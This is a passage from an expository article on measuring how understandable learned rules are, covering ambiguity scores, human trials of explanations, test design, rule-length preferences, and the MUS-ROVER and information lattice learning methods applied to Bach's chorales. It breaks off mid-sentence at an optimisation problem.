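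They also had a model reword ambiguous rules, and this too made judgements more consistent. But a designer who revises a learned rule only to reduce disagreement could make it worse, because a rule such as "Refuse everyone" is perfectly clear but can be inaccurate. The designer should also test each revision's accuracy on held-out data.

Asking whether a sentence seems clear is a poor substitute for having people apply it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask raters two questions about each case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater scores 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and 0.5 for neither. With x̄ as the average over raters, the ambiguity for that case is

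d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

and the rule's score is the average of d over all cases. If eight of ten raters think that a rule permits a case and two think that it prohibits it, d is 0.64. An even split gives 1. So does a case in which all ten answer "neither", as they might if the rule is "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student uses AI to practise for a test. The score therefore includes uncertainty that all the raters share as well as disagreement between them.

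Dong and colleagues also used language models in place of human raters. They compared the two only on university policies on speech, where the models' scores correlated substantially with the human scores. The method also worked on policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, but asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was did not. The scores depend on the cases and raters, so a designer can use them to compare wordings of one rule but not to certify a wording as clear.

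If a rule exists only as a sentence, the designer should report the rule's accuracy and who or what applied it. If a language model applied it, the report should include the model's version and the prompt. When the decisions affect people, it is safer to turn the sentence into a formal rule, test that rule and use it to make the decisions.

### An explanation that judges preferred and learners did not need

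A sentence can also be clear and still teach readers nothing. Ai and colleagues (2025) studied this using electrical circuits. In each circuit, power flows from batteries through gates to a light bulb, and exactly one gate is faulty. Supplying power at a test point shows whether the fault lies before that point. The best first test divides the suspect gates into two nearly equal groups, so either result rules out about half of them.

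The learning system Hopper found this strategy as a series of five logic programs, each learned from one circuit. The first program identifies gates whose power all flows through a given point, and the last chooses the test with the most balanced groups. Two language models trained on computer code translated the programs into plain English, and a third model combined their versions into an explanation. Three models scored the explanations from 1 to 10. The researchers checked the top quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons.

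The judges preferred this pipeline's explanations to hand-made templates on two older tasks, a board game and a sorting problem, but that comparison didn't include the circuits. The templates had helped people learn in earlier experiments as captions for pictures, so presenting them as plain text may have put them at a disadvantage. The judges' instructions also listed depth, creativity and level of detail among the qualities to consider, which probably favoured longer explanations. The three judges scored one explanation 8, 6 and 9 even though its method, counting the gates before and after each test point, doesn't work in circuits with branches.

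Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online for the human trial and excluded six for taking too long. Of the rest, 40 taught themselves from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read the pipeline's explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Everyone then chose the best first test in 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list, which calls for the same strategy.

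An answer's score depended on how much uncertainty the chosen test would remove. If the smaller group contains a share p of the suspects, the test removes

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of uncertainty. With eight suspects, a split into four and four removes 1 bit, two and six removes 0.81, and one and seven removes 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem always earned 1.

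They had registered their main analysis in advance. It used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone's scores and produces a larger H the more the groups differ:

| Problems | H | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 2.28 | 0.32 |
| Water pipes | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Ordered lists | 1.77 | 0.41 |

None of these differences is significant, so neither kind of explanation produced a detectable benefit over self-teaching for participants as a whole.

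Ai and colleagues suggest that the pipeline's long explanations overwhelmed people, which is plausible given the texts. The expert explained how to choose a test in 38 words. The pipeline's explanation took about 320 and introduced four new terms, including "Circuit Divider" and "Optimal Test Finder". Another possible cause is that the pipeline's text for the second lesson appears to reverse a relation. In the expert's version, one group consists of gates whose cables all lead to the test point. The pipeline's version describes gates that get all their power from the test point, which would put them on the other side of it. If the relation is reversed, some participants may have done badly because they followed the explanation.

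A further analysis looked at the 56 participants who did better on their first problem. On circuits, those with the expert's text scored significantly higher than those who taught themselves (by 1.08 standard deviations, p = 0.046) and those with the pipeline's text (by 0.97 standard deviations, p = 0.038). The pipeline's text again showed no advantage over self-teaching (p = 0.75). Among these 56 participants, the expert's text showed similar advantages for slower readers on ordered lists and for faster readers on the harder water-pipe problems.

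These results are exploratory because they come from comparisons outside the registered main analysis. Researchers who divide participants in enough ways will find some significant differences by chance. The groups were also small, with an average of 19 stronger starters per condition before the division by reading time. Ability was judged from a single problem, which is a rough measure. Oddly, the benefit appeared among slow readers on one task and fast readers on another. Confirming it would require a new trial that defines the stronger starters in advance and recruits many more of them.

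## Testing whether readers understand the rules

The circuit trial showed that opinions about an explanation are a poor substitute for testing its readers. Such a test needs only the rules, some new cases and a group of the people who will use the rules, but its design can greatly change what the scores mean.

### Setting up a test

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan officers can use a new rule set. The designer could take these steps:

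1. Say who the readers are and what training they have, and recruit people from that group.
2. Choose a task that resembles what the readers will do with the rules.
3. Decide whether the rules stay in view while people answer.
4. Prepare new cases and work out the correct answer to each from the rules.
5. Find out how well similar people answer without the rules.
6. Record every answer, the time it took and the reader's confidence in it.
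7. Before anyone takes the test, fix the number of readers, the grounds for excluding someone and the main comparison.

Officers who will be able to consult the rules at work should also have them during the test. Hiding the rules can change the result of a comparison, as it did when Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared trees with weights.

The mix of test cases also affects the score. If the rules approve 90% of applicants, an officer who answers "approve" every time scores about 90% on a random sample without reading the rules. On a test with equal numbers of approvals and refusals, the same officer scores 50%. A balanced test doesn't directly give the error rate to expect at work, but the designer can calculate it from the officer's accuracy on each type of case. An officer who is right about 70% of refusals and 95% of approvals scores 82.5% on the balanced test, and would score 92.5% on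 ordinary applicants (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 95%).

Step 5 is necessary because people can often answer from common sense or from examples. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built this baseline into each person's test. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted the outputs of models that judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000. The forward simulation test had four stages:

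1. Participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. With those cases out of sight, they predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new cases again.

The gain from the explanations is readers' score after seeing them minus their score before. Hase and Bansal tested readers on different cases from the ones explained, because an explanation often reveals the model's output for the case it explains.

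Before seeing explanations, participants answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Only two of the five kinds of explanation significantly improved accuracy in any test. LIME, which lists the features that pushed a single prediction up or down, added 11 percentage points on incomes. Comparisons with typical cases added 10 points on counterfactual questions. Anchors, the if-then rules for single predictions, added 5 points on incomes, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

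Even the two significant gains are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about one would look significant even if no explanation helped. Participants also saw the 16 examples twice, so practice may explain part of any gain. A second group that studies the same examples twice without explanations would show how much. The gain can also be negative, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) interprets as a sign that explanations sometimes mislead.

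A test should record both time and accuracy, because people can trade one for the other. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), 40 people in one experiment and 220 in another worked out abstract rules and applied them. As the session went on, they started their answers sooner, but their accuracy fell slightly. A designer who looked only at time would conclude that they were improving. These changes can also make later rules look easier or harder than they are if every reader gets the questions in the same order, so each reader should get them in a random order.

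The same experiments found that people who got a problem wrong often gave similar wrong answers, which suggests a shared misreading. All wrong answers to a yes-or-no question look alike, so the designer should also ask readers which line of the rules they used. Readers' confidence shows whether they notice their mistakes. People judging temporal formulas were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and readers like that won't know when to ask for help.

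### What each task can show

| Task | Question for the loan officer | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | What is the decision for this applicant under the rules? | The officer can apply the rules | Whether the officer can explain or dispute a decision |
| Checking an output | The computer refused this applicant. Do the rules support that? | The officer can catch a decision that departs from the rules | Whether the officer could reach the decision alone |
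| Counterfactual simulation | What change would get this applicant a loan? | The officer knows which facts matter in this case | Whether the officer knows the rest of the rules |
| Restating the rule | How would you describe these rules to a colleague? | The officer can pass the rules on | Whether the officer applies them correctly |
| Finding an error | One of these lines is wrong. Which one? | The officer can compare the rules with what they know about lending | Whether someone who fails misread the rules or knows too little about lending |

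Researchers use two versions of counterfactual simulation. In the first, the reader has to name a change to the case that would change the output. In the second, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, the reader sees a case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the case. Hase and Bansal chose the second because it is easier to run with many people, but if there are only two possible outputs, a reader can guess correctly half the time. The first is closer to the situation of a refused applicant who asks what they would need to change.

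Forward simulation is the natural test for officers who will apply the rules themselves, while checking an output suits those who will review a computer's results. Counterfactual questions suit officers who handle complaints. Finding an error is closest to an auditor's work, but it is the hardest test to run fairly because the results depend on how much each reader already knows about lending.

### Recipes and medicines for aliens

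*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how different kinds of complexity affect readers of rule sets. Participants read rules about what an alien likes to eat or which medicines suit its symptoms. They had to answer from the rules because they had no prior knowledge of the aliens. Each question was about a different alien, so participants could not carry over what they had learned. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains and which drugs as antibiotics.

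The participants' task was to check an output. They saw some facts about the alien, the rules and a recommendation, and said whether the recommendation fitted. Half of the recommendations did. The rules stayed in view, and the instructions put accuracy first and speed second. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so that they could vary one or two properties at a time:

- Length: 2, 6 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the part of each line that names the foods or drugs.
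- Intermediate concepts: between one and five. For example, an alien that was coughing or checking the news counted as "windy", and another line said what a windy alien wanted. In half of the questions the concept had a name and a line of its own. In the others, the rules spelled out "coughing or checking the news" wherever they needed it.
- Repetition: the same condition appeared between one and five times.

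Each of the three experiments had a recipe version and a medicine version, and the researchers recruited 100 people for each of the six versions. After excluding people who failed the practice questions, they analysed data from 452 of the 600.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiments with similar settings and added two tasks. In forward simulation, participants chose foods or drugs that would suit the alien. In counterfactual simulation, they said whether changing one fact would alter the alien's satisfaction with a recommendation. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed responses from 367.

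The table gives the estimated extra seconds per question. Each range covers the recipe and medicine versions, and the estimates are based only on correct answers.

| Change to the rules | 2018 (checking an output) | 2019 (all three tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more food or drug term per line | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
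| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

After correction for the number of tests, the effects in the two rows about concepts were significant in both versions of both studies. Extra lines had a significant effect in both versions in 2018 but in only one in 2019. Repetition had a significant effect in only one of the four experiments. Lage and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers have worked on reducing the overlap between rules, which amounts to reducing repetition, even though length and new concepts slow readers down more.

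Accuracy hardly changed. In 2019, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected it. In the 2018 medicine version, people made significantly more errors with longer rule sets and significantly fewer with more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity may make people slow down and think more carefully.

Satisfaction mostly followed the same pattern as response time. In the 2018 study, participants rated each explanation from 1 to 10, and each extra line lowered the rating by nearly 0.2 points. In the 2019 study, they rated difficulty from 1 to 5, and each extra concept raised the rating by about 0.2 points.

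The type of question mattered more than any property of the rules. In the 2019 experiment on length, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people rated them one point harder. The odds of a correct answer were also four to five times lower, even though the counterfactual questions were yes-or-no and therefore much easier to guess than the forward simulation questions, which asked people to choose foods. A good score on forward simulation is therefore weak evidence that an officer can handle complaints.

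Narayanan and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time, but the names added time when readers had to learn them on the spot and use them only once or twice. "Windy" is an arbitrary name for coughing or checking the news, so readers had to look it up, which meant finding two lines instead of one. In the 2019 version, each named concept also appeared only twice after its definition, so the name saved little reading. This result does not necessarily contradict the advice to name useful concepts, because a loan officer who already knows the word "overdrawn" would not need to look it up. Designers can use the extra time measured in the experiments to decide whether a new concept is worth adding.

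### Why slower reading need not mean more errors

A reader who meets a harder rule can take longer over it or risk a mistake. The alien experiments encouraged people to take longer, because the instructions put accuracy first and there was no time limit. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit, and accuracy fell sharply. Many participants answered as time was running out, because they preferred a hasty answer to none.

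Rules that take longer to check in an unhurried test may therefore lead to more errors when readers are rushed at work. By the 2018 estimates, a rule set with ten lines takes about half a minute longer to check than one with two. An officer with 100 applicants a day would need roughly 45 more minutes. The longer rules may cause few extra errors if the bank allows that time, but otherwise officers will probably start skipping lines. The designer should give readers the same time in the test as they will have at work.

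Differences in response time can be unreliable too. An average taken only over correct answers leaves out the people who found a question too hard, and those people may have been the slowest or the quickest to give up. Reporting the time for wrong answers separately helps, because quick ones suggest that readers skipped something and slow ones suggest that they tried and failed to follow the rule.

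### Longer rules that people find more believable

Shorter rules generally do well when people are tested on using them. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people also find shorter rules more plausible. They asked crowdsourced participants to compare pairs of learned rules, one short and one long. The rules in most pairs applied to a similar number of cases and were about equally reliable. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

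The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, which is positive if people tend to favour the longer rule, negative if they favour the shorter one and zero if length makes no difference.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgements | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
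| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.84 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People preferred longer rules on two of the four subjects and showed no preference on the other two. The strongest result comes from only ten pairs of rules, so it may depend partly on the content of those particular rules.

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules to a well-known error. In a 1983 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Eighty-five percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The comparison with rules is imperfect because an extra condition makes a rule apply to fewer cases but may make it right about a larger share of them. Preferring the longer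 rule therefore isn't necessarily a mistake.

Some participants may also have misread the word "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, so a rule for countries that are "EU members and Serbo-Croatian-speaking" could seem to cover more countries than it does. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added screening questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all be true. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for rules about cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for those about mushrooms (τ = 0.28).

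Two further experiments tested what else makes a rule believable. For cities and mushrooms, a rule seemed more plausible if it contained even one condition that people considered highly relevant, and longer rules are more likely to contain one. For films, people saw how many cases each rule covered and how often it was right. They favoured rules with a higher success rate (τ = 0.24), but the number of cases had no detectable effect on their preferences. In one pair, the first rule was right for about 52% of 995 films and the second for about 53% of 55 films. The second rate is much less certain, so the one-point difference means almost nothing. Designers who show success rates next to rules should therefore omit rates based on very few cases or clearly mark them as uncertain.

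### Solutions that look easier to understand

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare solutions to a packing problem, where the goal is to fit as much as possible into a few bins of limited size. Such a problem often has several equally good solutions. Participants first solved seven problems themselves, then saw pairs of optimal solutions to the same problem and said which was easier to understand. The main study analysed judgements from 73 people, about 23 each.

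Three properties predicted which solutions people chose. People preferred solutions in which the bins and items appeared in order of size. They preferred solutions close to those produced by the simple method of taking the largest bin first and repeatedly adding the largest item that fits. They also preferred bins with simple contents, such as a few items that fill the bin almost completely. A difference of one standard deviation in one of these properties lowered the chance of choosing the more complex solution by 9, 8 and 6 percentage points respectively. Together with a measure of how diagonal the layout looked, the three properties explained only about 8% of the variation in choices.

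The finding about order is the easiest for rule designers to use, because the lines of a rule set, unlike those of a rule list, can be reordered without changing any decisions. The other two findings suggest that when several rule sets are equally accurate, designers could choose the one closest to how people in the field already reason. But that assumes that preferences about packing also apply to rules, which the study didn't test.

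Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which solutions people preferred, not how people used them. They suggest that later studies ask people to finish a partial solution, find errors in one, or adapt it to new requirements. Their response times also show that indirect evidence can be unreliable. In an earlier exploratory study, people answered faster when the two solutions differed more in any of the three properties. In the main study, only differences in closeness to the simple method had this effect, which was about 4% per standard deviation.

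Liking a rule, believing it and being able to use it are different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which 100 students judged larger models more understandable when the subject was familiar (employment conditions) and less understandable when it was not (contact lenses). But when Huysmans and colleagues had people use models the same year, participants generally made more errors, answered more slowly and felt less confident with the larger ones. A bank may need to test both what its officers think of a rule and how well they use it, since they may ignore a rule they don't believe. If a short rule works well in tests but seems too brief to be convincing, the designer can add the supporting facts in a note without changing the rule's conditions. In a study that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, doctors found rules more plausible when supporting facts were added.

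### Predicting correctly without knowing the rule

Forward simulation is the measure of legibility, so it matters whether people who pass a simulation test have understood the rule. Baer and colleagues provide some of the best evidence. Their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak for class A or a valley for class B, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band marked where the AI had "looked" but not what it had found. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it.

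The experiment varied how much of the band covered the true location. Each person saw only one level:

| Overlap with the true location | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who stated the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Readers' accuracy was significantly lower at the 70% and 55% levels than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A small error in an explanation may therefore do readers little harm, or it may lower their accuracy by several points. Everyone saw some kind of band, so the experiment also can't show whether the worst bands misled people or merely failed to help.

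Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With perfect bands, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, which someone guessing has only about a 0.6% chance of doing. Many of the rest were close to guessing, so few participants scored near the 69% average. A designer should plot each reader's score, since a bank with some officers at 95% and others at 50% needs to train the second group, while a bank where everyone scores 72% probably needs a better rule.

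Of the 23 accurate participants, only 12 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong pattern, such as the general trend of the line, and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people who stated the rule correctly, 12 also predicted accurately. With 85% overlap, however, only 8 of the 17 who stated the rule predicted accurately.

Some of the 11 accurate participants who did not state the rule may have understood it but struggled to describe an abstract shape. Others may have learned to react to the shape under the band without forming any idea of what the AI was doing. The two coders initially disagreed about 27 of the 200 descriptions, so the categories are not exact. Still, the results give a designer good reason to use both tasks when officers have to explain decisions. The problem may be smaller with written rules, because an officer can read the rule, whereas Baer and colleagues' participants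 had to work it out.

### Faults that make a test misleading

Researchers often exclude people who fail practice questions, because some participants click through a study to collect the payment. But some of those who fail may be honest readers who find the rules confusing. A high exclusion rate and high scores among those who remain can be signs of this. Lage and colleagues excluded 59% of their recruits, compared with 25% in the 2018 study, and both papers warn that the exclusions may have raised accuracy. Suppose that 40% of recruits pass the screening and score 90%, while the others would have scored 50%. The published figure would be 90%, although the average for everyone would be 66%. Screening also doesn't reliably remove guessers. In the 2018 study, a participant could pass by answering three practice questions correctly or, failing that, two more. Someone guessing "yes" or "no" at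 random would have passed about 34% of the time (1/8 + 7/8 × 1/4).

Screening does more harm when it differs between the groups in a comparison. The extra questions about "and" raised the failure rate from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. The weaker preference for long rules among those who passed may therefore reflect a different mix of people as well as a better grasp of "and". Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by screening people before assigning them to groups. A designer can also report the results both with and without the excluded readers.

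Ratings mislead when they measure a general impression. People's answers to different rating questions then correlate with each other but not with their test scores. Baer and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 among five ratings, but at most 0.24 between any rating and accuracy. With the least accurate bands, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group scored barely better than chance. Hase and Bansal likewise found that ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped. People gave high ratings to a combination of four explanations that brought no clear improvement. In the alien experiments, ratings did follow response times, but Lage and colleagues note that participants earned more per hour if they finished faster, so they may simply have liked the quick questions.

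An artificial task can also give misleading results about real work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, used the same simulated AI in two experiments about whether a plate of food was high in fat. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the plates. It explained its decisions with either photos of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and trusted and preferred the photos. In the second, people made the decision themselves with the AI's advice. They trusted and preferred the lists, but were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they had the photos.

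This fault shows up as a ranking that changes when people start making their own decisions. Readers in a simulation test have to study the rules, but officers with a queue of applicants may only glance at them. Simulation is still a sensible first step, because officers who can't apply the rules when they try won't apply them when they are busy. But before adopting the rules, the bank should run a trial in which officers make complete decisions, including some where the rules give a bad result. Asking officers to think aloud may distort the trial, since Buçinca and colleagues found that talking can make people put in more effort than usual.

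Finally, readers may already know the answers. A music student who has learned to avoid parallel fifths can apply a rule against them without reading it. A high score before readers see the rules is a sign of this problem, and it leaves little room for improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gives this as one reason an explanation may appear to have no effect. A test without a baseline has the opposite problem, because it counts what readers already knew as an effect of the rules.

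Suppose the bank's rules predict repayment correctly for 80% of applicants. An experienced officer who ignored the rules but always guessed repayment correctly would still match their predictions 80% of the time. Hase and Bansal addressed this by choosing test cases so that the model was right about half of them, which would lower this officer's score to 50%. Testing on an invented subject, such as the tastes of aliens, also works, but officers then can't use their experience to spot a faulty line in the rules. For a test with real officers, it is better to keep the real subject and include enough applicants for whom the rules give a surprising decision.

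## Learning the rules of Bach's chorales

Readers' prior knowledge of a subject can distort a test of legibility, but it also makes it possible to check what a system has learned. Music theory suits such checks because many of its rules are in textbooks. *Learning Interpretable Musical Compositional Rules and Traces* (Yu, Varshney and colleagues, 2016) applies MUS-ROVER, a system that learns such rules from music, to Johann Sebastian Bach's chorales, which are hymns set for four voices. The system produces rules for writing this kind of music rather than new pieces. Unlike the bank's if-then rules, each rule is a table of probabilities that describes what Bach tended to do.

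### Chords as numbers

The four voices, from highest to lowest, are soprano, alto, tenor and bass. MUS-ROVER numbers their pitches so that middle C is 60 and each next piano key up, black or white, adds 1. An interval is the distance between two pitches. Notes 12 apart are an octave apart and share a letter name, so the remainder after dividing a pitch by 12 identifies the note. A remainder of 0 is C, 4 is E and 7 is G.

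The data are 370 chorales, all moved to the key of C. The system cuts each chorale into equal slices of time and records the four pitches in each slice, so a long note counts more than a short one. It ignores everything else in the score, such as metre.

To build a feature, the system chooses one or more voices and applies simple arithmetic to their pitches. Yu and Varshney, in *MUS-ROVER*, use the chord (76, 67, 58, 48) as an example, with the soprano first. Some of its features are:

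| Voices | Arithmetic | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soprano | Remainder after dividing by 12 | 4 | The soprano sings an E |
| Soprano and bass | Order | Bass below soprano | The voices have not crossed |
| Soprano and bass | Difference (28), then remainder | 4 | A major third, plus two octaves |
| All four | Remainders, then sort | 0, 4, 7, 10 | The notes are C, E, G and B flat |

There are 15 ways to choose at least one of the four voices, and the 2016 version combined these choices with a few kinds of arithmetic to produce 63 features.

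### A rule as a histogram

The system turns a feature into a rule by working out how often each value occurs in the chorales. The rule is the resulting histogram. The feature for the interval between soprano and bass has 12 possible values, apart from rests. Its histogram has tall bars at unisons and octaves (0), thirds (3 and 4), fifths (7) and sixths (8 and 9), all of which musicians call consonant. In words, the rule is "The soprano and bass usually form a consonant interval."

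The sentence is easy to understand, but it leaves out how strong the tendency is. Entropy, which measures how evenly a histogram spreads its probability, gives some idea of this:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

Entropy is 0 bits if one value always occurs, and log₂ n bits if n values are equally common. Yu (2019), in *Automatic Concept Learning via Information Lattices*, lists the rules in order of entropy. These are five of them:

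| Feature | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Order of soprano and bass | 0.000 |
| Order of all four voices | 0.691 |
| Soprano's note, ignoring octaves | 2.934 |
| Interval between soprano and bass, ignoring octaves | 3.066 |
| Exact pitches of all four voices | 10.091 |

The first rule, that the soprano is above the bass, is practically certain. The interval rule is much looser. Its entropy is 3.07 bits, but it could be at most 2.58 bits (log₂ 6) if only the six consonant values ever occurred. Other intervals must therefore occur at least about a tenth of the time, so it would be wrong to read the sentence as saying that Bach never used dissonance.

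The last rule in the table is the full list of chords with their frequencies. Probability is spread across the chords as widely as if about 1,100 of them were equally common.

### Rules that depend on the previous chord

MUS-ROVER represents rules about what happens next with a separate histogram for each value that a feature had in the previous chord. For example, one histogram shows the intervals between soprano and bass that follow an octave, and another shows those that follow a fifth.

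Octaves between the soprano and bass are common, but they are much less likely right after another octave. This matches the textbook rule against parallel octaves, which is similar to the one against parallel fifths. The drop is visible only when the histogram for "after an octave" is compared with the general histogram, so a reader who looks only at the first could easily miss it. Another rule is that a tritone, a tense interval of six half steps, is most often followed by a third or a sixth, which musicians call a resolution.

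A later rule describes whole chords by their notes, ignoring octaves and which voice sings what. After a chord of D, F, G and B, the most likely next chord is C, C, E and G. This is the standard move from a dominant seventh to the home chord. But D, F, G and B may not be the most likely chord before C, C, E and G, because many other chords can lead there too. In *Human Evaluation of Interpretability* (Yu, Taube and colleagues, 2020), students often made the mistake of reversing the condition in this way.

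Describing the previous chord by a feature also makes better use of the data. Four voices on 88 piano keys can form about 60 million chords (88⁴), so most chords never occur in 370 chorales. The interval between soprano and bass has only 12 values, and the chorales contain examples of what follows most of them.

Rules that depend on different parts of the context can conflict. In one example from Yu's thesis, 16 rules applied to the next chord, and no set of probabilities satisfied them all. A compromise that gave every rule equal importance satisfied none exactly. Yu's alternative selects some rules and ignores the rest. At one setting, it satisfied seven rules almost exactly, which is easier to explain than 16 rules that hold only roughly.

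### The teacher and the student

A list of 63 histograms, with many more for different previous chords, is too long to read from start to finish. MUS-ROVER therefore also chooses an order in which to learn the rules. It does this with two programs called the teacher and the student:

1. The student starts with no rules and gives every possible chord the same probability.
2. For each feature, the teacher compares the student's histogram with Bach's.
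3. The teacher picks a feature with a large gap between the two, while favouring low entropy, and adds Bach's histogram for that feature to the rules.
4. The student changes to the most uniform distribution of chords that satisfies all the rules so far.
5. The programs repeat steps 2 to 4.

At first, the student puts the soprano above the bass about half the time, while Bach almost always does. The order of these two voices is therefore a natural rule to learn early.

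To measure the gap between two histograms p and q, the teacher uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log₂(pₙ/qₙ).

The gap is 0 when the histograms are identical, but it usually changes if p and q swap places. When p is the student's histogram, the gap is very large if the student often does something that Bach almost never did. According to Yu, this order tends to produce rules about what Bach avoided, and the opposite order tends to produce rules about what he liked. The order affects which rules a reader sees first, although both orders describe the same chorales.

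In 2017, *Towards Deep Interpretability (MUS-ROVER II)* introduced a second version that also skips rules that would teach the student little. For example, once the student has the order of all four voices, it doesn't need a separate rule for the order of soprano and alto. The teacher also skips a feature if the gap is below a tolerance that the user sets. A larger tolerance makes the course quicker but less detailed.

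### Partitions, projection and lifting

In *Information Lattice Learning*, Yu, Evans and Varshney (2023) turned this loop into a general method and also applied it to chemical compounds. They explain its basic operations with a biased die whose faces, from 1 to 6, have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

A partition divides the possible outcomes into groups so that every outcome belongs to exactly one. One partition of the die's outcomes is {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, and another is {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. A musical feature also defines a partition, because it groups together all chords with the same value of that feature.

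Projection adds up the probabilities in each group, and the result is a rule:

- Faces 1 to 4 have probability 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7, so faces 5 and 6 have 0.3.
- Odd faces have probability 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6, so even faces have 0.4.

Lifting goes in the opposite direction, from the rules to a probability for every face. Many sets of probabilities satisfy both rules, so lifting chooses the most uniform one, which here means the one with the smallest sum of squares, q₁² + q₂² + … + q₆². With no rules, it gives each face a probability of 1/6.

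Neither rule distinguishes face 1 from face 3, or face 2 from face 4, so each pair shares its probability equally. If c is the probability of face 5, the two rules determine the rest:

- Faces 1 and 3 each have (0.6 − c)/2.
- Faces 2 and 4 each have 0.35 − (0.6 − c)/2 = 0.05 + c/2.
- Face 6 has 0.3 − c.

The sum of squares is then

2 × ((0.6 − c)/2)² + 2 × (0.05 + c/2)² + c² + (0.3 − c)² = 3c² − 1.1c + 0.275.

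This is smallest when 6c = 1.1, so c is about 0.183. The other probabilities follow:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual die | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lifted from the two rules | 0.208 | 0.142 | 0.208 | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.117 |

The largest loss is that the two rules do not distinguish face 1 from face 3, although the actual die lands on 3 three times as often as on 1. The rules also omit how the two properties are related. Small odd faces (1 and 3) have a combined probability of 0.4 on the actual die and about 0.417 after lifting.

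A rule about the four combinations of the two properties would correct the second loss but not the first. Its groups would be {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5} and {6}, so the probabilities of faces 5 and 6 would be exactly right, but faces 1 and 3 would still have 0.2 each. This finer partition is the join of the original two, the coarsest partition that separates every pair of faces that either of them separates.

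Even rules that together distinguish every face may not recover the die's probabilities, because lifting still makes the distribution as uniform as the rules allow. Replacing the rule about faces 1 to 4 with one about the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} makes all six faces distinguishable. Lifting that rule together with the odd-and-even rule still gives face 1 a probability of 0.183 instead of 0.1.

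The method is named after the lattice that partitions form, an ordered structure in which any two partitions have a join and a finest partition that is coarser than both. In *(Re)discovering Laws of Music Theory Using Information Lattice Learning*, Yu, Varshney and colleagues trace the idea of an information lattice to a 1950 talk by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

### The optimisation problem

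Information lattice learning searches for a small set of simple rules from which lifting recovers the original distribution well. If ξ is the original distribution, R is a set of rules and ↑R is the result of lifting them, the problem is to

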